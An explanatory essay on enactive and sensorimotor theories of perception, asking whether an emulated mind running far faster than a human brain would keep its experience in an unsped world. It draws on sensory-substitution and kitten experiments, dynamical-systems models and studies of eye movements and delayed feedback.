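# Enactivism, sensorimotor coupling and whether an accelerated mind needs an accelerated world

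## What do enactive and sensorimotor theories say that experience depends on?

Enactivism is a family of views in philosophy and cognitive science on which experience is something an organism does in interaction with its surroundings. It competes with the more familiar view that the brain builds an inner model of the world from sensory signals, and that experience accompanies this model. The word "enaction" entered the field in 1991 with *The Embodied Mind*, a book by biologist Francisco Varela, philosopher Evan Thompson and psychologist Eleanor Rosch. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Enactivism* entry, they defined cognition as the "bringing forth" of domains of significance through an organism's activity. A related group of sensorimotor theories grew out of vision research about ten years later.

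In all these theories, experience depends partly on the body and its surroundings, where events take time. An arm takes a certain time to swing, and a cup to fall. A mind running on fast hardware might think a thousand times faster than a human brain, but arms and cups would move no faster than before. Whether such a mind would still have experiences like ours depends partly on what experience requires, and enactive theories differ on that.

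### The rules that link movement to sensation

O'Regan and Noë (2001), in *A sensorimotor account of vision and visual consciousness*, ask why seeing feels different from hearing when nerve impulses from the eye and the ear are much the same. They answer that the two senses obey different rules for how sensory input changes as the perceiver moves, which they call sensorimotor contingencies. When you rotate your eyes, the image on the retina shifts and distorts. It goes blank when you blink and flows outward when you walk forward. Blinking and moving your eyes don't change what you hear, but turning your head changes the delay between a sound reaching one ear and the other.

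O'Regan and Noë's best example is a straight line. If you look at the middle of a long horizontal line and then raise your eyes a little above it, the image falls across a different part of the curved retina, and the active patch in the visual cortex changes from a fat bar into a thin banana shape. If you slide your eyes along the line instead, its image still falls on the same receptors, because a line shifted along its own length is the same line (they assume for simplicity that it is infinitely long).

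The invariance holds however the brain encodes the image. Let *s* be the pattern of receptors that the line stimulates, and *C*(*s*) be whatever the brain makes of that pattern, where *C* can be any fixed code, however scrambled. If a movement leaves *s* unchanged, it leaves *C*(*s*) unchanged too. So a brain with no information about its own wiring could still discover that it faces a straight line by registering which movements make no difference. On the usual view, the brain has to correct the banana back into a bar before we can see the line as straight, but the sensorimotor view requires no correction, because being straight, for a perceiver, just is having this invariance.

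A device that O'Regan and Noë take from work by Lenay strips the idea down further. A blindfolded person wears one light sensor on a finger, and hears a beep or feels a buzz whenever it points directly at a lamp. That is all the sensation there is, and yet users soon say that they sense something out in front of them. To see where the information about distance comes from, mount the sensor on a jointed arm whose upper part has length 1. Let α be the angle between the upper arm and the torso, and β the angle between forearm and upper arm. Every posture that keeps the sensor on a lamp at distance *L* satisfies

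*L* = sin α − cos α · tan(α + β).

The beep is the same for a near lamp and a far one, but the two joint angles must follow a different curve for each lamp to keep the beep going.

The theory also requires the perceiver to have mastered a rule of this kind, because the rule makes no difference to a creature that can't use it. O'Regan and Noë compare the perceiver to a missile that homes in on an aircraft. When the missile turns left, the target shifts right in its sights. A working guidance system is tuned to that relation, while a broken one still receives the picture but can't use it. The mastery is practical. Nobody could list all the distortions that a curved surface undergoes as we move around it, but we notice at once when new glasses change them. O'Regan and Noë add that the perceiver must be exercising the mastery now, since everyone has many skills for things that are not currently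 in view. To be fully aware of the red of the car ahead, for example, a driver must also be using this exercise of mastery in thinking and planning.

The mastery seems to count as "exercised now" even when a person isn't moving. If you rest your hand on a bottle without moving it, after a while very little stimulation reaches you, but you still feel a bottle because you are ready for what would change if your hand slid up to the neck. Users of the light sensor likewise feel the lamp's presence when there is no beep. Barandiaran, in *Pushing the accelerator on enactive perception*, sees this as the real difficulty for the strongest forms of enactivism. However long we explore a thing, some of what we perceive in it will be available but not yet explored, and our knowledge of those possibilities must have some basis in the brain. That makes it harder to explain why experience also needs the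 rest of the loop.

Noë's book *Action in Perception* (2004) develops the philosophical side. In *Précis of Action in Perception*, Noë (2006) argues that all perception is like that of a blind person tapping around a cluttered room, who perceives it bit by bit through skilled movement. His central claim is that the ability to perceive consists in having sensorimotor knowledge. If that is right, someone who doesn't know how sensations vary with movement could have normal sensation and still not see, a condition called "experiential blindness". Noë finds cases of this in people who had cataracts from birth and later had them surgically removed. One of them, S.B., saw a blur where the surgeon's face was, and worked out that it was a face because a voice came from it. Noë acknowledges the objection that eyes and visual cortex may deteriorate through years of disuse, in which case the patients'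 sensations weren't normal.

Noë thinks a second case escapes the objection. In experiments by the psychologist Ivo Kohler, people wore prism spectacles that shifted or reversed the light reaching their eyes. The prisms kept the light sharply focused but changed how the input varied with head movements. At first this disrupted the wearers' vision, and one subject described walls that slanted down to the road and a truck that bent as he watched it. Active exploration eventually restored normal sight, and taking the spectacles off then caused the same disruption again. This is good evidence that spatial vision depends on a learned relation between movement and input. It is weaker evidence that experience as such depends on that relation, since the subject was still having visual experiences when he saw the truck bend. Noë says that the blindness is only partial, and that light, dark and colour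 survive.

### Enactivism about living things

The older, enactive branch of these theories starts from biology. In 1991 Varela, Thompson and Rosch defined enaction as "A history of structural coupling that brings forth a world", where structural coupling means that an organism and its environment shape each other over a long time. Thompson (2025) revisits this definition in *Enaction as the bringing forth of worlds* and compares it with Noë's position. Both positions treat perception as guided action. Noë long resisted the claim that we bring forth a world, holding that we make our experience but not the world itself, though he has since softened this view. Thompson holds that experience and the world can't be separated. On his account, animals with different senses and habits live among different colours, and what counts as a straight line for a perceiver depends on how it can move and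 sense.

Thompson's *Mind in Life* (2007) ties this to what it is to be alive. Living things make and maintain themselves, which Varela and his fellow biologist Humberto Maturana called autopoiesis. A Mind & Life Institute feature on Thompson's work gives the single cell as the easiest example to see, since the cell's chemistry builds a membrane and the membrane holds the chemistry together. In *Horizons for the Enactive Mind*, Di Paolo, Rohde and De Jaegher (2007) state the condition more generally. A system is "operationally closed" if every process in it depends partly on other processes in the same system. When such a system is also precarious, meaning that it can fail, things in its surroundings become good or bad for it, as sugar is good for a bacterium that lives on it. They call this sense-making and treat it as the defining property of a mind. They conclude that a system whose identity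 comes entirely from a designer, and which cannot rebuild itself by its own actions, only follows the laws of its design, however lifelike its behaviour.

In this tradition, experience depends on more than the sensorimotor loop. *Sensorimotor subjectivity* (2012) distinguishes self-regulation, sensorimotor coupling and interaction with other people, and treats self-regulation as essential to being alive and sentient. Thompson and Cosmelli (2011), in *Brain in a Vat or Body in a World*, hold that consciousness is a process by which a whole organism regulates its life, so it requires at least a living body.

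These differences matter when we apply the theories to particular cases. Someone lying still in a dark room has all the sensorimotor knowledge that Noë requires in his book, but is exercising little of the visual part of it, as O'Regan and Noë require for seeing. A robot might master and exercise the sensorimotor contingencies of its camera, but it would still not meet Thompson's or Di Paolo's requirements, because it does not keep itself alive.

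### Two experiments on self-movement

In *Seeing with the skin* (1970), White, Saunders and colleagues described a machine that turns a television picture into touch. The user sits in a dental chair with a 20-by-20 grid of 400 small vibrators in its back. Each one buzzes when its part of the camera's view is bright. The camera stands on a tripod, and the user can aim it. The team tested 30 blind people, 25 of them blind from birth, and more than 50 sighted people.

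One task was to tell a circle, a square and a triangle apart. With a fixed camera and no feedback, people were still close to chance after 60 trials. When the experimenters corrected mistakes, accuracy rose to 60 per cent after 54 trials, and each answer took about six seconds. When people could also pan the camera, they got every answer right by their third block of 18 trials, in a second or less. Some of the improvement therefore came from the correction, but movement added a large further improvement.

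People's reports changed too, from feelings on their backs when the camera was fixed to objects in front of them when they moved it themselves. Some ducked when a turn of the zoom lever suddenly enlarged the image. O'Regan and Noë repeat a story about one well-trained user who threw his arms up in front of him, although he sensed the object only as a pattern on his back. They count the importance of camera control as empirical verification of their theory's central idea. White and colleagues were more cautious, calling it at least plausible that people attribute what they sense to a stable outside world if, and only if, the input shifts in exact correlation with their own movements of the sensor.

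They also withdrew their early impression that people could recognise hardly any forms with a fixed camera. Later, six experienced blind users judged whether bars ran vertically or horizontally while hardly moving the camera. They took 1.2 seconds on average, against 1.1 for sighted people looking at a screen, and the two groups together made one mistake in 480 judgments. On a harder task, judging which edge of a tilted checkerboard was further away, all the blind users scanned busily and were right 83 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for the sighted group. So control of the camera seems to matter most for depth and for the sense that things are out there, though a trained user can pick up a simple pattern without it.

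Briscoe (2015), in *Bodily Action and Distal Attribution in Sensory Substitution*, offers a rival explanation of why control helps, in which the user's perceptual system works out the most probable cause of the buzzing. Normally, the most probable cause of a sensation on your back is something touching it. If the buzzing changes whenever you turn a camera, that explanation becomes unlikely. Since you know which way you have turned the camera, you can also place the objects it shows in relation to your own body. If this is right, the user needs up-to-date information about where the camera is pointing, and moving it oneself is just a convenient way to get that information. The results from 1970 fit both accounts. Testing between them would require moving the camera for the user while keeping the user reliably informed of its position. If Briscoe is right, objects could still appear out in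 front.

Richard Held and Alan Hein (1963) had already tested the role of self-movement in kittens that were just learning to see. They reared the kittens in the dark and put them, in pairs and for three hours a day, into a lit carousel. One kitten walked and pulled the carousel round. The other was kept from walking, and the mechanism carried it through the same motions, so both received much the same visual stimulation. Afterwards each kitten faced a "visual cliff", a sheet of glass with a shallow drop under one side and a deep one under the other. The kittens that had walked told the two sides apart, but those that had been carried showed no sign of doing so.

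The experiment became famous and is still disputed. In 1970 Hein and his co-workers let kittens use one eye while walking and the other while riding. The kittens later passed the test with the first eye and failed it with the second. This rules out that riding had made them timid or clumsy in general, but they may still have paid less attention during the rides, an explanation that Walk and colleagues pursued in 1988. They gave some kittens toy racing cars to watch, and let others set off a go-cart by lifting their heads. The kittens that attended more to their surroundings learned to see depth without walking. But they could move their heads, which gave them some control over what they saw, so it is difficult to call them passive in the relevant sense.

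The philosopher Jesse Prinz, a critic of Noë, has dismissed the original result on the grounds that the riders simply lacked practice at walking near edges and that nobody ever replicated the study. Barandiaran replies that the walkers had had no practice with edges either. He also cites studies of kittens with damaged eye muscles, whose visual cells became unresponsive to certain features depending on which eye movements the animals had lost. Prinz also points to infants with wasted muscles, who come to understand space normally, but Barandiaran answers that their eyes and heads still move. Barandiaran seems to have the stronger case on these details, but he makes a more important concession, which is that an ability may need different things to develop than it needs to run. A kitten might have to walk to learn to see depth, but still see it afterwards when riding in a carriage. The carousel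 experiment therefore doesn't show whether an adult mind, with its skills already in place, would lose anything if its loop with the world changed.

### Fast minds and their worlds

An accelerated mind could be an emulation, a computer model of a particular brain that is detailed enough to reproduce its processing. In *Everything and More* (2022), Eric Mandelbaum is sceptical on the whole about the prospects for such models, mainly because a diagram of the brain's wiring may leave out features that experience depends on. He mentions in passing that a stored human-level intelligence could operate much faster. He thinks the claim that minds need bodies is only a small obstacle, because it restricts the hardware's environment rather than the hardware itself. Anyone able to copy a whole brain could also supply some equivalent of perceptual inputs and motor outputs, along with a few objects to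 interact with. A mind that runs fast raises the further question of how fast the inputs should arrive and the objects should move.

An accelerated mind runs through the same sequence of states as a human-speed mind in less clock time, which is the time an ordinary clock measures. The speed-up factor, *k*, is how many times faster it runs. Mind time is clock time multiplied by *k*, and it measures how much processing the mind has done. This definition does not imply anything about felt duration, which is how long an experience seems to last to the one who has it.

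A cup that falls from a table 80 centimetres high reaches the floor after about 0.4 seconds. For a mind that runs *k* = 1,000 times faster than ours, that is 400 seconds of mind time, or nearly seven minutes. With *k* = 1,000,000, it is more than four and a half days. This is an unmatched world, in which the surroundings keep their usual rate while the mind runs *k* times faster. In a matched world, the surroundings and the mind's body also run *k* times faster. When *k* is 1,000, the cup then lands after 0.4 thousandths of a second on the clock, which is 0.4 seconds of mind time, the same as for us. Ordinary cups don't fall that fast, so a matched world for a very fast mind would probably have to be virtual.

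Whether any of this bears on experience depends on which kind of dependence the theories mean. Philosophers distinguish causal dependence from constitutive dependence. When a friend introduces two strangers and they shake hands, the handshake depends causally on the friend, though the strangers might have met by accident and shaken hands in exactly the same way. The handshake depends constitutively on the two hands, because they are part of what it consists of. Noë holds that experience depends constitutively on sensorimotor skill. The philosopher Ned Block, whose objection Thompson and Cosmelli set out, replies that Noë has mistaken a cause for a constituent. Block argues that if the right pattern of brain activity were to occur, the experience would occur with it, whatever the body was doing.

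The rule for the straight line doesn't depend on speed, since sliding your eyes along the line changes nothing however fast they move, so an accelerated mind could go on knowing such rules. But exercising them takes a body that moves and a world that responds, and in an unmatched world both are slower than the mind by a factor of *k*. If the live loop between mind, body and world is part of experience, stretching it a thousandfold might alter the experience or end it. If the loop only causes experience, the experience should survive as long as something produces the right processing, and a recording might do that as well as a world. A matched world would keep pace with the mind, but perhaps only by giving it a simulated body, which on the life-based view may be the wrong kind of body at any speed.

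## What happens to the loop when only the mind is sped up?

Speeding up the mind alone leaves the loop closed. The mind still moves the body, and the body's movements still change what the mind senses. The only difference is that far more thinking fits between an action and its result. The cognitive scientist Randall Beer's mathematical description of such loops makes the consequences fairly easy to derive. Beer (1995), in *A dynamical systems perspective on agent-environment interaction*, models a creature and its surroundings as two dynamical systems, or sets of quantities that change over time by fixed rules. Each system affects the other, so the creature's behavior is generally the joint product of both.

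### Two equations for one loop

In its barest form, the loop is a pair of equations:

*dm/dt* = *k* · *F*(*m*, *s*(*w*))

*dw/dt* = *G*(*w*, *a*(*m*))

Here *t* is clock time, *m* is the complete state of the mind, and *w* is the complete state of everything else. The left-hand sides are the rates at which *m* and *w* change. *F* is the rule by which the mind changes, given its present state and its sensory input *s*(*w*). *G* is the rule by which the world changes, given its present state and the action *a*(*m*) that the mind commands. The speed-up factor *k* is 1 for a human-speed mind. The world is unmatched because *k* does not multiply *G*.

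The body belongs in *w*, since arms and eyes don't speed up when the mind does. Buhrmann, Di Paolo and Barandiaran (2013) divide the system differently in *A dynamical systems account of sensorimotor contingencies*, with separate equations for the environment, the body's posture, the sensors, the internal state and the motor commands. They allow that the choice of boundaries is partly a matter of convenience, as long as the boundaries stay fixed throughout the analysis.

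Now measure everything in mind time, τ = *kt*. One second on the clock is *k* seconds of mind time, so every rate shrinks by a factor of *k*:

*dm/dτ* = *F*(*m*, *s*(*w*))

*dw/dτ* = (1/*k*) · *G*(*w*, *a*(*m*))

The mind's equation no longer contains *k*, and the world's equation now contains 1/*k*. Measured in its own time, the mind works as it did before, while everything outside it happens *k* times more slowly. Mathematicians routinely use this change of variable for systems with a fast part and a slow part; *On Tykhonov's theorem for convergence* (1998) uses it with a small number ε in place of 1/*k*. Speeding up a mind is therefore equivalent to slowing down its world, so experiments that delay or slow an ordinary person's feedback are relevant evidence.

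If the world speeds up too, both rules carry a *k*:

*dm/dt* = *k* · *F*(*m*, *s*(*w*))

*dw/dt* = *k* · *G*(*w*, *a*(*m*))

In mind time both factors cancel, leaving the equations for a human-speed mind in an ordinary world. So if the original mind and world follow the paths *m*₀(*t*) and *w*₀(*t*), the accelerated pair follow *m*₀(*kt*) and *w*₀(*kt*). They pass through the same states in the same order, in 1/*k* of the clock time. This holds exactly for any *F* and *G*, but it requires every process in the world to run *k* times faster, including falling. A falling cup must reach *k* times the speed in 1/*k* of the time, so gravity has to be *k*² times stronger, or a million times stronger for *k* = 1,000.

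In *Emulating insect brains for neuromorphic navigation* (2024), Schreiber, Wunderlich and colleagues give a small example of speeding up a mind and its world together. They ran a network modelled on part of a bee's brain on a chip whose electronic neurons are 1,000 times faster than biological ones, and simulated the bee's body and surroundings on the same chip. An outward flight lasted 50 milliseconds, equivalent to 50 seconds for a real bee. The team chose the length of the flights to keep the ratio between flight time and the speed of neural activity biologically realistic, and the network steered the simulated bee home.

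Only a matched world guarantees that an accelerated mind runs through the same states as its original. In an unmatched world, the rule *F* stays the same but the input arrives *k* times too slowly, so the mind's states soon diverge from the original's. Even if experience depends only on brain activity, as Block holds, an unmatched world would still change the experience by changing that activity.

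### Falling cups and slow muscles

A cup dropped from height *h* lands after √(2*h*/*g*) seconds, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.8 metres per second squared. The mind time of the fall is therefore *k*√(2*h*/*g*). The table gives this time for a one-metre fall, along with round figures for three things a body does.

| Event | Clock time | Mind time at *k* = 1,000 | Mind time at *k* = 10,000 |
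|---|---|---|---|
| A cup falls one metre | 0.45 s | 7.5 minutes | 75 minutes |
| A person takes one walking step | 0.5 s | 8 minutes | 83 minutes |
| A glance: the eyes jump to a thing and rest on it | 0.3 s | 5 minutes | 50 minutes |
| A muscle starts to pull after the command to move | 0.05 s | 50 seconds | 8 minutes |

The muscle delay is the shortest of these and probably the most disruptive. At *k* = 1,000, a mind that decides to lift a finger waits 50 seconds of mind time before the finger moves, and then minutes more while it rises. During a glance, the eyes jump in roughly a twentieth of a second, and we don't notice the image sweeping across the retina. For the accelerated mind, that sweep would last most of a minute.

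Milan's blog post *On the potential of superfast minds* reproduces a description of such a mind from the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014). At *k* = 10,000, Bostrom writes, you could watch a friend's dropped teacup descend "over the course of several hours", with time to read a couple of scientific papers and take a nap. By the formula, the fall takes only 75 minutes of mind time from one metre and about 92 from a metre and a half. A three-hour fall would need a drop of 5.7 metres, or a mind running about 24,000 times faster than ours. The friend would still have time to show dismay, because people begin reacting after about a fifth of a second. That is 33 minutes at this speed, a little before the midpoint of a 75-minute fall. Bostrom's other figures hold up. He has the same mind writing a doctoral thesis in an afternoon, and four hours at *k* = 10,000 is about four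 and a half years.

None of this settles how long the fall would seem to last, since mind time measures only processing. Bostrom recognizes the practical difficulty. According to *Superintelligence 5*, a reading-group summary of his chapter, a very fast mind might cope with its slow surroundings partly by being very tiny or virtual. Both are ways of speeding up *G* as well as *F*.

### A world that hardly moves

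As *k* grows, the right-hand side of the world's equation in mind time shrinks towards zero. The world becomes nearly fixed, and the mind follows its own rule as it would under constant input.

Bockmayr (2014), in *Singular perturbation theory*, sets out the standard theorem about this limit, which is due to the mathematician Tikhonov. Suppose that for each fixed state of the world the mind has exactly one resting state, *h*(*w*), and that it returns there after small disturbances. Suppose also that it starts near enough for the resting state to draw it in. Then, for large *k* and over a limited stretch of clock time, the world follows approximately

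*dw/dt* = *G*(*w*, *a*(*h*(*w*))).

The mind no longer has its own equation. At every instant it has already settled, so its action, like a reflex, depends only on the current state of the world.

A human mind is unlikely to meet these conditions. People's mental states keep changing even when they face an unchanging scene. They remember things, make plans, get bored and eventually fall asleep. An accelerated mind would presumably do the same, and could do much of this while a cup fell. Its body would be too slow to follow every change in the mind's commands, and would respond mainly to their average. If the mind ordered a hand to move left and right a hundred times in a few thousandths of a second, the hand would hardly move.

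Researchers already model cognition as if the world were briefly frozen. *Static-dynamic hybridity in dynamical models of cognition* discusses the "quasistatic approximation", in which a modeller treats a changing quantity as constant for a moment to see where the rest of the system is heading. This is a simplification for ordinary animals, because the input changes before the nervous system has settled, but it would be nearly accurate for a sufficiently fast mind.

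Extreme speedup can remove abilities that a network has only when it is coupled to something else. In *The Dynamically Extended Mind*, Froese, Gershenson and Rosenblueth (2013) evolved two simulated agents that interact through sound, and found that their networks did things when coupled that they could not do alone. The philosopher Michael Wheeler picks out oscillation as an example. Each agent's artificial nervous system has only one variable, and such a system can't oscillate under constant input. Its equation then gives each value of the variable a single direction of change, so the variable can't pass through the same value on the way up and again on the way down. Coupling makes oscillation possible because the input can differ between the two passes. If we sped up that one-variable network enough, its input would barely change while it settled, and it would spend nearly all its mind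 time at rest. A brain has billions of variables and can oscillate by itself, so it wouldn't lose rhythm in general, but it might lose particular rhythms that it shares with a moving body.

### An agent that needs its own slowness

*The Dynamics of Active Categorical Perception in an Evolved Model Agent* (Beer, 2003) describes a more detailed case. A simulated disc slides left and right while a circle or a diamond falls towards it. The disc senses the falling object with seven rays, which 14 simulated neurons connect to two opposing motors. Beer used an evolutionary algorithm, which repeatedly varies the best performers and keeps the improvements, to find a network that makes the disc catch circles and avoid diamonds. The best network averaged 97 per cent performance over 10,000 random trials.

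The agent sweeps back and forth beneath the object, overshooting each time it passes the middle. If the object is a circle, the sweeps get smaller until the agent stops underneath, but if it is a diamond, the agent eventually moves away. The agent overshoots because its neurons take time to respond to new input, so it is still acting on old input as it crosses the middle. Beer calls this lag "neuronal inertia". Each neuron's lag depends on its time constant, and speeding up the agent's mind by a factor of *k* would mean dividing every time constant by *k*. Beer reports that shortening the time constants of the neurons between eye and motors sharply reduces the agent's ability to tell the shapes apart.

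Beer's analysis also shows what a very fast version of the agent would do. Beer mapped each position of the object to the sideways speed that the agent would eventually adopt if the object stayed there. The real agent always lags behind this map, and its success depends on the lag. Beer notes that describing an agent by such a map becomes mathematically rigorous when the agent is much faster than its input, so a greatly accelerated agent would follow the map. Its behavior still wouldn't be purely reflexive, because at some positions the network has more than one resting state, and the one it reaches depends on its past.

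Stopping the object's fall disrupts the behaviour as well. When Beer held objects at a fixed height of 75 units, the agent centred itself under the circle and avoided the diamond. At 50 units it did the reverse. Beer concludes that the distinction between the shapes arises over time as network, body and falling object interact, and that the network on its own doesn't really "know" the difference.

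This is good evidence that changing the ratio of timescales can ruin a skill, but not that a fast network couldn't have the skill. Evolution had tuned this network to objects that fall at one fixed speed, and might well have found another method if the neurons had had short time constants. A fast network could also have imitated slow neurons by sending signals around circuits of fast ones.

### Losing the ratio and losing control

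If a mind is accelerated but its world is not, it therefore immediately loses the accustomed ratio between its own timescale and the world's, and learning cannot restore it. The mind may also lose control of its body, though it can often regain that control.

A small model shows the difference. Suppose that a hand is a distance *x* from its mark. It drifts back by itself at a rate *c*, and the mind adds a push *m* that builds up for as long as the error lasts:

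*dx/dt* = −*cx* − *m*

*dm/dt* = *kbx*

The number *b* is how strongly the mind reacts to error. With *c* = 5, *b* = 6.25 and time in seconds, the hand at *k* = 1 overshoots once, by about a seventh of the original error, and settles within two seconds. At *k* = 1,000 the push builds up so fast that the hand swings back and forth about 13 times a second, and each swing is only 18 per cent smaller than the last. The human-speed mind could tolerate a delay of about a second before its corrections began to increase the error, but the accelerated mind can tolerate less than a thousandth of a second, so the 50-millisecond muscle delay makes its swings grow.

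Dividing *b* by 1,000 restores the mind's control. The product *kb* returns to its value at human speed, so the hand moves exactly as it did before in clock time. The mind has learned to react a thousand times more gently in each second of mind time. But the hand still takes two seconds to settle, which is now 33 minutes of mind time, and retuning does not shorten this.

Engineers routinely use fast controllers on slower machines, such as the electronics that steer aircraft and robots. A fast mind might even control its body better than we do. Someone who sees a cup slip takes perhaps a fifth of a second to react, nearly half the time the cup takes to fall. An accelerated mind would need almost none of that time for thinking, so it could send its command while most of the fall remained. The remaining limits would be the muscle delay and the speed of the arm. People can adapt to delayed feedback,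 but only within limits, so it is uncertain whether a human mind could retune itself this far.

### Which loss matters to which theory?

We can't tell from the mathematics which of these losses affects experience. Beer, in *On the Proper Treatment of Dynamics in Cognitive Science*, warns that the bare idea of a dynamical system is too weak to be a scientific theory of anything. A theory of experience must also specify which features of the loop matter. Buhrmann and colleagues give useful definitions for this, and argue that the term "sensorimotor contingencies" has been used for four different things.

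They use "sensorimotor environment" to mean the set of ways input would change with any movement, given a particular body and surroundings. To find it, they open the loop and treat motor commands as if someone could choose them freely. The mind's own activity plays no part in it, so neither does *k*. O'Regan and Noë's rule for the straight line belongs to the sensorimotor environment.

Rules about rates are less likely to hold. Buhrmann and colleagues test their definitions on a simulated agent that moves along a line past bell-shaped bumps and has to approach narrow bumps and leave wide ones. Its input is the rate at which its distance reading changes, which is higher on the steep sides of a narrow bump. If an accelerated version calculated that rate in mind time, every bump would seem *k* times flatter. A narrow bump could then produce the weak signal that used to indicate a wide one.

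The sensorimotor habitat is the set of paths that the agent follows once the loop is closed. Buhrmann and colleagues compare the sensorimotor environment to a room, whose walls limit what a person can do there but don't determine whether they meditate or exercise. The habitat depends on the agent's internal dynamics, so it changes when *k* does. Lenay's lamp finder shows how the environment and the habitat are related. The equation linking the arm's joint angles to the lamp's distance contains no time, but a user learns the distance only by moving the arm along the right curve and correcting the movement whenever the vibration stops. To a mind at *k* = 1,000, a one-second sweep of the arm would seem to last nearly 17 minutes, and the mind would have to remember the start of the sweep until the end.

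A sensorimotor coordination is a path in the habitat that reliably serves a goal. For example, we can judge softness by squeezing a sponge until it resists and registering how far our fingers have travelled. This depends on pressure relative to distance, so the coordination should survive acceleration if the mind retunes its grip. Buhrmann and colleagues reserve the term sensorimotor strategy for organised sets of coordinations that an agent prefers by some standard, such as speed or accuracy. Acceleration could change these strategies even when control is perfect. We might squeeze a sponge three times to be sure, but a mind that had to wait a quarter of an hour for each squeeze would probably settle for one.

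O'Regan and Noë's theory depends mainly on control, because it requires the perceiver to exercise mastery of the rules. Buhrmann and colleagues describe O'Regan and Noë's working missile as having coordinations and the broken one as lacking them. By that standard, an accelerated mind that has just lost control is like Kohler's subjects when they first put on their prisms, and it can perceive again once it has retuned itself. Long waits needn't matter, just as they don't for the hand resting on a bottle. But O'Regan and Noë also explain the character of each sense by its rules, and in mind time the rules about rates have changed. Their theory therefore seems to imply that experience in an unmatched world would be different, but it gives little reason to think that experience would be absent.

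A theory that identified experience with the actual course of the interaction would be much more sensitive to the ratio. On such a view, experience depends on the habitat, which changes as soon as the mind speeds up, and perfect control wouldn't restore it. For the life-based enactivism of Thompson and Di Paolo, the ratios inside the organism matter as well. A living brain depends on a heart and lungs that supply oxygen as fast as the brain uses it. If its neurons could run a thousand times faster in an unaltered body, they would exhaust the supply almost at once, however well the mind could steer a hand.

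## How does human perception cope when the timing of the loop changes?

Nobody has sped up a human brain, so the nearest evidence comes from experiments that change the timing of the loop while the brain runs at its normal rate. The rescaling result gives a rough way of comparing such experiments with acceleration. For an accelerated mind, the 50-millisecond muscle delay lasts 50*k* milliseconds of mind time. An experimenter who delays a person's feedback by *d* milliseconds therefore adds as much waiting as the muscle delay alone would add at

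*k* = 1 + *d*/50.

A delay of 100 milliseconds corresponds to *k* = 3, and a delay of one second to *k* = 21. This comparison understates the effect of acceleration, because acceleration stretches the movement itself as well as delaying its result.

### Pictures that stay still on the retina

Our eyes jump to a new spot two or three times a second and drift slowly between jumps. In the early 1950s, the physicist Robert Ditchburn in Britain and the psychologist Lorrin Riggs in the United States found ways to cancel the effect of these movements. They attached a tiny mirror to a contact lens and used it to steer a projected picture so that its image stayed on the same receptors as the eye moved. People saw the picture fade within seconds. Roberts, Wallis and Breakspear (2013), in *Fixational eye movements during viewing of dynamic natural scenes*, give the usual explanation that neural responses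 die away rapidly when the image is still.

In this result, seeing stops when the perceiver's movements no longer change the input, which a sensorimotor theorist might welcome. But experimenters can restore a faded picture by making it flicker or by moving it themselves, so vision seems to need change here, whoever causes it. *Fixational Eye Movements Enhance the Precision of Visual Information* fits this reading. It reports that pictures reconstructed from the recorded activity of primate retinal cells improved as the simulated drift grew larger, with no perceiver involved. However, *Inferring visual space from ultra-fine extra-retinal knowledge of gaze position* presents evidence that the brain keeps track of the eye's drift and uses it to locate things. So there is a loop even at this tiny scale, though it isn't what prevents fading.

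Michele Rucci's laboratory has measured what eye movements contribute to ordinary sight. Intoy and Rucci (2020), in *Finely tuned eye movements enhance visual acuity*, recorded seven people reading the 20/20 line of an eye chart. Their eyes drifted about 15 per cent more slowly than when they stared at a dot, and the small jumps between letters closely matched the letters' spacing. When a display cancelled the image's movement, acuity fell by more than 0.15 on the standard logarithmic scale, or at least two lines of the chart. People would still be able to read at that acuity, but the letters would have to be about 40 per cent larger.

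If an accelerated mind's eyes kept their biological speed, their drift would seem to move the image more slowly. Yang, Victor and Rucci (2025), in *Residual Foveal Motion Facilitates Processing of Visually Tracked Objects*, measured average drift speeds of roughly 70 to 80 arcminutes per second, an arcminute being a sixtieth of a degree. Early studies gave a much lower figure, 5 arcminutes per second according to *Micro-pursuit*. The speed of a wandering path depends on how finely you measure it, which may explain part of the gap. Over short stretches the path is smooth, so we can convert either figure to mind time by dividing it by *k*. The table shows how long the image would take to move by one arcminute, the width of a stroke in a 20/20 letter. The last column assumes that the eyes jump 2.5 times a second.

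| Speed-up factor | Drift speed in mind time, taking 75 arcminutes per second | Mind time to move one arcminute | The same, taking 5 arcminutes per second | Mind time between jumps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75 arcminutes/s | 0.013 s | 0.2 s | 0.4 s |
| 10 | 7.5 arcminutes/s | 0.13 s | 2 s | 4 s |
| 100 | 0.75 arcminutes/s | 1.3 s | 20 s | 40 s |
| 1,000 | 0.075 arcminutes/s | 13 s | 3.3 minutes | 6.7 minutes |

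At *k* = 10, the image would still move at a speed that early researchers would have thought normal. At *k* = 1,000, it would hardly move between eye jumps. A motionless scene might then fade within seconds of mind time, stay faded for minutes, and come back at the next jump.

Yang and Rucci's team asked nine people to judge the tilt of a striped patch, which either stood still or slid across the screen while they followed it with their eyes. During tracking, the image moved more widely over the retina, and people became better at judging broad stripes and worse at judging fine ones. Slower movement should have the opposite effect and favour fine detail, so broad shapes would probably be the first to become hard to see.

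Vision scientists disagree about how much drift matters in everyday looking. Gur (2025), in *Seeing on the fly*, objects that the supporting experiments tested people for much longer than the roughly 200 milliseconds that the eye normally drifts between jumps, and argues that vision depends mainly on the jumps. In *The visual system does not operate like a camera*, Rucci and colleagues reply that even brief pauses leave plenty of time for drift to produce a useful signal. An accelerated mind would have difficulty on either view, because its eyes would jump too rarely and drift too slowly for its speed of thought.

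Whether the scene would fade depends on where in the visual system fading happens. A biological retina would keep adapting at its biological rate, so its cells would respond to the drift as before. Only fading that arises later, in the accelerated part of the system, would get worse. If engineers replaced the retina with an emulated one that also ran *k* times faster, the whole visual system would receive a nearly still image. They could fix this fairly easily by shaking the camera *k* times faster, without speeding up anything in the scene.

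### Getting used to a late response

Delays affect the felt order of events as well as their visibility. In *Motor-Sensory Recalibration Leads to an Illusory Reversal of Action and Sensation*, Stetson, Cui and colleagues (2006) had 25 people press a key and say whether a flash came before or after the press. In one block, most flashes came 35 milliseconds after the press, the shortest lag the computer allowed. In another, most came 135 milliseconds after it. The remaining flashes came at unexpected times, some before the press.

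Once people were used to the longer lag, the flash had to come an average of 44 milliseconds later than before to seem simultaneous with the press. The shift was in this direction for 24 of the 25 people. A flash that came shortly after the press now often seemed to come before it. When the key rose by itself and tapped the person's finger, the shift was only 16 milliseconds and could have been chance. Acting seems to matter for this shift, but not for fading.

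During the illusory reversals, brain scans showed extra activity in a frontal region that researchers associate with conflict. Stetson's team took this as a sign that the brain keeps an older, less flexible estimate of timing alongside the adapted one.

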